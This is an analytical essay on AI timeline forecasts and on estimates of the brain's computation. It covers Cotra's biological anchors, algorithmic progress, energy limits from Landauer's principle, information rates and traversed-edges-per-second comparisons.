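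*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that Yudkowsky's point about method still stands. It says that estimating how much computation AGI requires is the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Alexander thinks her estimates fit how far AI has come and how far it still seems to have to go, but nobody can check that impression until someone has built AGI.

The trends since 2020 are good evidence that computation is a useful measure of progress, but much weaker evidence that we can use the brain to estimate how much computation is enough. Faster algorithms strengthen Yudkowsky's objection in one respect. If algorithms improve threefold a year, as they did by the estimate Alexander uses, a given result takes about 240 times less training computation after five years. The amount required therefore depends on the methods available at the time, and a fixed figure based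 on the brain can't account for those improvements.

### How the forecast has fared

As of October 2026, no system is generally accepted as able to do everything a person can, so Cotra's date could still be right, but most forecasters now expect such a system sooner. Alexander puts current expectations between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and Cotra had moved her estimate to 2040 by 2022.

Alexander traces the error mostly to one input, the rate at which the computation needed for a fixed result falls. Cotra started from a study of image classifiers in which it halved every 16 months. Researchers had worked directly on improving that result, so she expected slower progress on harder problems. *Draft report on AI timelines* gives her adjusted halving time as two to three years, an improvement of about 1.3 to 1.4 times a year. According to Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI, the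 actual improvement was about 3 times a year. Even the unadjusted 16-month figure would have given only 1.7 times a year. Alexander's explanation is that researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for those image classifiers, but had more left to find for the most advanced AI systems.

Together with growth in computing power, this made effective computation for training grow by a factor of about 10.7 a year instead of the expected 3.6. Alexander suggests that the gap to human-level AI was twelve powers of ten in 2020. If so, closing it would take 22 years at the expected rate and 12 at the actual rate, assuming each stayed constant. In 2023, Tom Davidson updated the model to allow for AI speeding up its own development, which moved the central date from 2053 to 2043. In 2025, John Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's version and got 2030.

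At the same growth rates, the estimate for the brain has little effect on the forecast date. If the computation needed to train a network is proportional to the computation needed to run it, a tenfold higher estimate of the brain's FLOP/s delays the forecast by 1.8 years at the expected rate and by about one year at the actual rate. Moving from the bottom of Carlsmith's range to the top, a factor of 10,000, delays it by about seven years at the expected rate and four at the actual rate. Larger networks also need more examples, which could double these delays. An error in the growth rate affects the date more because it compounds every year.

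Some critics had noticed this kind of weakness at the time. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out that much of the forecast depended on the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, and that Cotra had said she spent the least time on algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for uncertain rates. The model gave less than a 10% chance that AGI would arrive as early as many forecasters now expect.

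Few of the most discussed current forecasts depend on the brain. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, praised Cotra's model, but according to *Contra Alexander's Half Defence* he replaced the biological anchors with his own estimates of the computation AGI requires. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, writes that both it and Kokotajlo's group have relied heavily on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland concluded that this length was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5, and both moved their forecasts about a year and a half earlier, from late 2029 and early 2032. Lifland said his main reasons were the faster growth in task length and the performance of coding agents in real use. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of how capable an AI must be to automate programming, after one new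 model impressed him.

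## Limits set by energy and by information rates

Because computation takes energy, the highest estimates, such as the 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s based on Beniaguev and colleagues' network, can be tested against the brain's small energy supply. The brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of the body's supply. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) reports that a demanding task raises the brain's energy use by only about 5% above rest.

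### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least heat a computer must give off when it erases information. A memory cell that could hold either 0 or 1 has two possible states. After the computer resets it to 0, it has only one. The cell's entropy, a measure of how many states it could be in, has fallen by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. At absolute temperature T, this takes an amount of heat

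E = kT ln 2

The brain's temperature is about 310 kelvin (37 °C), which gives

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 = 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit

20 W ÷ 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ J ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits a second

The 20 W budget is a high estimate of the power available for computation. Most of the estimates Carlsmith found were between 10 and 20 W, and perhaps 25 to 40% of the energy goes to housekeeping, such as making proteins. Correcting for both would lower the limit by less than a factor of ten.

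Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, gives a higher limit of 1.6 × 10²² erasures a second, because he takes the energy needed for one erasure to be 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ J. The formula gives this value with the base-10 logarithm of 2 (0.301) instead of the natural logarithm (0.693), so he probably used the wrong one.

The slip also affects Sandberg's comparison of synapses with the Hodgkin-Huxley model. He credits each synapse with the 1.2 million FLOP/s needed to run that model, and finds that the energy supply permits about 17 erasures per FLOP. With the correct logarithm, it permits 7. He concludes that synapses are "fairly computationally efficient", but this assumes that a synapse does as much computation as it takes to run the equations that describe it.

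### From erasures to FLOPs

A FLOP turns two numbers into one. If each number has n bits, the result has room for only half of the information in the inputs, so the computer loses about n bits unless it also keeps an input. Real circuits lose more, because they erase intermediate results too. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) puts the realistic loss at about n log n bits. Carlsmith cites much higher figures for existing digital designs. For 8-bit numbers, the limits are:

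| Assumption about each operation | Bits erased | Most FLOP/s on 20 W |
|---|---|---|
| Erases only n bits | 8 | 9 × 10²⁰ |
| Erases n log₂ n bits | 24 | 3 × 10²⁰ |
| Uses the most economical current type of digital multiplier (8n² bits) | 512 | 10¹⁹ |
| Erases one bit for each of 3,000 transistors | 3,000 | 2 × 10¹⁸ |

The first row, rounded up, is the source of Carlsmith's energy-based bound of 10²¹ FLOP/s.

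A computer can avoid the limit by not erasing anything. If it adds 5 and 3 and keeps the 5 along with the 8, it can recover the 3, so it has lost no information. Engineers call this reversible computing. At the end of a long calculation, the machine can copy the answer and then run the steps backwards, which undoes the intermediate results instead of erasing them. In theory this takes only modestly more time and memory, and 20 W would then set no limit on the number of operations.

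Reversible computing also needs hardware that wastes almost no energy, and several experts told Carlsmith that the brain is a poor candidate because it is warm, has large parts, relies on molecules diffusing through fluid, and has to boost its signals above the noise. But Paul Christiano pointed out that if evolution had access to reversible mechanisms, brains might have relied on them from the start. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, also thought that some processes in the brain could be close to reversible.

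Even if the brain does no reversible computing, the bound holds only if a computer can imitate the brain with at most one FLOP for each bit the brain erases. Landauer's principle limits the number of bits erased, but a process that erases one bit in a neuron might take many FLOPs to reproduce. Carlsmith thinks that one FLOP per erased bit is probably enough, but he bases this mainly on how much energy neurons waste. Christiano, for example, was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do the equivalent of one FLOP. The brain can use at most about 2 × 10²⁰ ATP molecules a second, which would put the limit at 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

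### Could neurons be running the seven-layer network?

At 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, the brain's energy supply would allow

7 × 10²¹ ÷ 2 × 10²¹ ≈ 3 erasures per FLOP

An irreversible 8-bit operation needs at least eight bit erasures. With the most efficient digital multipliers, the network would need about 3,000 W even if every erasure used the theoretical minimum energy. Neurons therefore cannot be running such a network as ordinary digital logic.

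Counting only the cortex makes little difference. The estimate falls to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, but the cortex uses about 44% of the brain's energy, which leaves about ten erasures per FLOP. That is just above the minimum of eight and far below the 512 erasures of a digital multiplier.

A computer could still need 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s to imitate the brain, because neurons may get the same results more efficiently. Currents that meet in a dendrite add up without any circuit for addition. Similarly, by Sarpeshkar's figures, an analogue circuit can multiply two 8-bit quantities with four to eight transistors, while a digital one needs about 3,000.

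A much smaller network predicted the same neuron equally well, which is still a better reason than the energy limit to doubt the 2 × 10²¹ figure. Scaled to the whole brain, the smaller network would require about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The energy limit would then allow 7,000 bit erasures per FLOP, so it does not rule out this lower estimate, even if the brain computed with digital logic.

### How far neurons are from the limit

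Neurons use far more energy than the theoretical minimum. By Lennie's figure, a spike uses 2.4 billion molecules of ATP. Each molecule releases about 25 kT, so a spike takes 6 × 10¹⁰ kT. Even if a spike conveys 10 bits, as Christiano roughly estimates, each bit takes about nine billion times Landauer's minimum.

The physicist David Wolpert expects a calculation based on Landauer's principle to overestimate the brain's computation substantially. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), he still considers the limit a serious challenge to the view that replicating the brain takes much more than 10²² FLOP/s. He also notes that some biological processes are very efficient. The machinery that builds proteins, for instance, uses only about ten times the minimum energy the principle allows.

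In 1998, Simon Laughlin and colleagues measured how much energy the visual system of blowflies uses per bit of information. *Brain activity and cognition*, a review, gives their result as 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ J per bit, about 17 million times the minimum. The review equates this with 10⁴ molecules of ATP, but those would release only about 10⁻¹⁵ J. Both values fall within the range that Carlsmith quotes from Laughlin and colleagues, 10⁵ to 10⁸ kT per bit for different synapses and cells. Human neurons may differ from a fly's, but they would have to be far more efficient to come near the minimum.

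*Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (Levy and Calvert, 2021) separates the energy that neurons use to compute from the energy they use to send signals over long distances. The abstract of the preprint, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, gives 0.1 W for computation and 3.5 W for communication. Levy and Calvert also find that computation in a neuron is 10⁸ times less efficient than the ideal.

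At the theoretical minimum energy per erasure, 0.1 W would be enough for about 3 × 10¹⁹ erasures a second. If neurons use 10⁸ times as much energy per bit, this falls to 3 × 10¹¹ bits a second, or about 20 for each neuron in the cortex. This figure supports low estimates, but it depends on what Levy and Calvert count as computation. Over very short distances, such as within a dendrite, computing with a signal is hard to separate from moving it.

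The rate at which a network loses information about its earlier state gives another estimate of how much information the brain erases. Sandberg cites simulations by Michael Monteforte and Fred Wolf in which networks of simple neurons lost about one bit per neuron for each spike. If 100 billion neurons each fired once a second, the brain would lose 10¹¹ bits a second, and erasing them at Landauer's limit would take only 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ W. The brain uses almost 10¹¹ times as much power. Sandberg points out that the Landauer figure is a very weak lower bound on the energy a brain-like system needs.

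In 1989 Ralph Merkle divided the brain's power by the energy of an actual signal, which is more informative than dividing it by a theoretical minimum. In an axon coated with myelin, the spike jumps between gaps in the coating, called nodes of Ranvier. Merkle took the energy per jump as 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ J and the usable power as 10 W, which allows 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps a second. He thought the number of synaptic operations was about the same. His estimate is close to the top of the range from counting synaptic events, but he assumed that all the usable power goes into these jumps.

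If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 W, it uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ J per FLOP. A chip needs the same amount of energy to add two 32-bit numbers, according to figures cited by Wu and colleagues. But fetching those numbers takes far more energy than adding them, so any advantage the brain has over a chip in energy use would come mainly from storing information where it uses it.

### Is the brain nearly as efficient as it can be?

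Jake Cannell, who writes online about AI and the brain, argues that the brain is close to the best possible trade-off between energy, size and speed, even though its energy use is far above Landauer's limit. His argument, as presented in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, an online discussion of the claim, starts with thermal noise. When a signal's energy is only about kT, random thermal motion is as strong as the signal, so a device that must be both fast and reliable needs many times the minimum energy.

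The argument then treats a wire as a row of tiny devices that each copy a bit to the next. Suppose that each device is about 4 nanometres long and uses 100 kT. A signal that travels 1 millimetre passes through 250,000 of them:

250,000 × 100 kT ≈ 10⁻¹³ J

At 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second, the total power is 10 W, about what the brain uses. Most of the brain's energy would then go into moving signals, as Levy and Calvert also found, and a better design could save little of it.

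The model of the wire is the weakest part of the argument. A wire that delivers a bit unchanged doesn't erase it, so Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy per nanometre. The energy a real wire loses depends on its material, its dimensions and the speed of the signal. Cannell's side accepts that wires can be reversible, but argues that reversible wires must be much larger or slower, so neither brains nor computer chips use them. That may explain why brains work as they do, but it doesn't show that no better design exists. The dispute also has little effect on estimates in FLOP/s, because Cannell already assumes 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second in the calculation.

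Ma and Guo (2026), in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, make a much stronger claim, that the brain uses only 1.26 times Landauer's minimum. They model the brain as groups of neurons arranged in spheres and calculate that it performs 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. A preprint with the same figures, *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025), sets out the energy calculation. It assumes that each FLOP erases 128 bits, the size of two double-precision numbers:

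6.24 × 10¹⁸ × 128 × 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ J ≈ 2.4 W

By their figures, the brain uses about 3 W for computing and communication, which gives the ratio of 1.26. Only the power comes from experimental data. The number of FLOPs comes from their model, and they chose the number of bits. With 8-bit numbers, each FLOP would erase 16 bits by the same rule, and the efficiency would fall from 79% to 10%. The firing rates in the model are also doubtful. In their example of ten connected neurons, the average rate is 167 Hz, about a thousand times Lennie's estimate for the cortex.

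*Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) estimates 1.2 × 10²¹ logical operations a second by a similar method. It treats the movement of single protons in ion channels as logical operations that each use Landauer's minimum energy. The estimate assumes that the brain works at Landauer's limit, so it can't be evidence that the brain does.

### Ten bits a second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people process about 10 bits a second across tasks involving typing, movement, perception and memory, while the senses take in about 10⁹ bits a second.

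*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains what the lower figure measures: how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person can remove each second. For typing, it is the number of characters per second multiplied by the information in each character. A fast typist writes 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each would carry log₂ 27 = 4.8 bits. But English is predictable (a "q" is nearly always followed by a "u"), so a character in ordinary text carries only about 1 bit. The typist therefore produces

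10 characters a second × 1 bit = 10 bits a second

Zheng and Meister suggest, half-jokingly, that a brain implant with a huge number of channels might convey language no faster than a phone call.

The comparison with the senses is open to objection because the two figures count different things. The typing figure leaves out everything that doesn't change the text, such as how hard the typist presses a key or when they blink, while the figure for the senses includes much that is irrelevant to any task. Describing the typist's hands by 40 joint angles, recorded ten times a second at 5 bits each, would take 2,000 bits a second, although the true information would be lower because many of the angles change together. The brain has to control those movements even if the text doesn't depend on their details.

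The sensory information rate also depends on where it is measured. Sarpeshkar, whom Carlsmith cites, estimates that the retina takes in 36 billion bits a second but sends only 20 million to the brain. Measured at the optic nerve, the information rate of seeing is two million times that of typing, rather than billions of times.

Ten bits a second can still be a good estimate of how fast people make choices in a task, but it doesn't limit the computation behind those choices. In 2019 researchers factored RSA-240, a 795-bit product of two primes. The work would have taken a single processor core about 900 years. Each prime has about 400 bits, and anyone who knows one can find the other by division. So the core would have produced an average of one bit of the answer about every two years, while performing billions of operations a second.

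Factoring also illustrates the gap between erasures and FLOPs. Each pair of primes has one product and each product has one pair, so in principle a computer could compute the primes from the product without erasing any information. It would still need an enormous number of operations.

A high rate of input doesn't imply a lot of computation, since a cable can carry 10⁹ bits a second without computing anything. We therefore can't infer much about the brain's FLOP/s from information rates unless we also know what happens between input and output.

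### Counting traffic inside the brain

Communication between neurons may be better evidence, because a computer's arithmetic is useful only if it can move data fast enough. Christiano roughly estimated that the brain moves 10⁹ bytes a second over long distances and 10¹¹ over short ones. A V100 GPU can move about 3 × 10¹¹ bytes a second to other chips and 10¹² to and from its own memory. If the brain compares no better with the V100 in computing than in communicating, matching it should take no more than the V100's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

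But the same reasoning gives a very different answer if we compare memory instead. Storing the brain's synapses would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together perform 3 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not check Christiano's figures and puts little weight on this method.

AI Impacts estimates the brain's performance in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a standard measure of how fast computers handle connections. In the test, a computer searches a large random network, moving from one point to all its neighbours, then to their neighbours, and so on. Its score is the number of connections it follows each second. AI Impacts treats neurons as the points and synapses as the connections, and counts each spike that arrives at a synapse as one traversal. Its estimate for the brain is therefore the same as its count of synaptic events, 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ a second.

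To convert this to FLOP/s, AI Impacts compared the two measures on eight supercomputers. The median machine followed 1.9 billion connections a second for every 10¹² FLOP/s, or one connection for about 530 FLOPs. At that ratio, the brain would perform

0.18 × 10¹⁴ × 530 ≈ 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

at the low end and 3.4 × 10¹⁷ at the high end.

The conversion assumes that the brain has the same ratio of arithmetic to communication as these machines. AI Impacts says it has not investigated whether this is true. Engineers chose that ratio to suit the programs their customers run. Modern graphics chips do more arithmetic for each byte they move than older processors did, so using their ratio would raise the estimate for the brain.

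The method also leaves out any communication within a neuron, including in the dendrites. It starts from a count of synaptic events, so it isn't independent of the estimates based on synapses. It replaces Carlsmith's 1 to 100 FLOPs per event with 530, a number that comes from supercomputers. For simple models of neurons, 530 is probably too high, since simulations such as CerebroSim leave nearly all of a supercomputer's arithmetic capacity unused.
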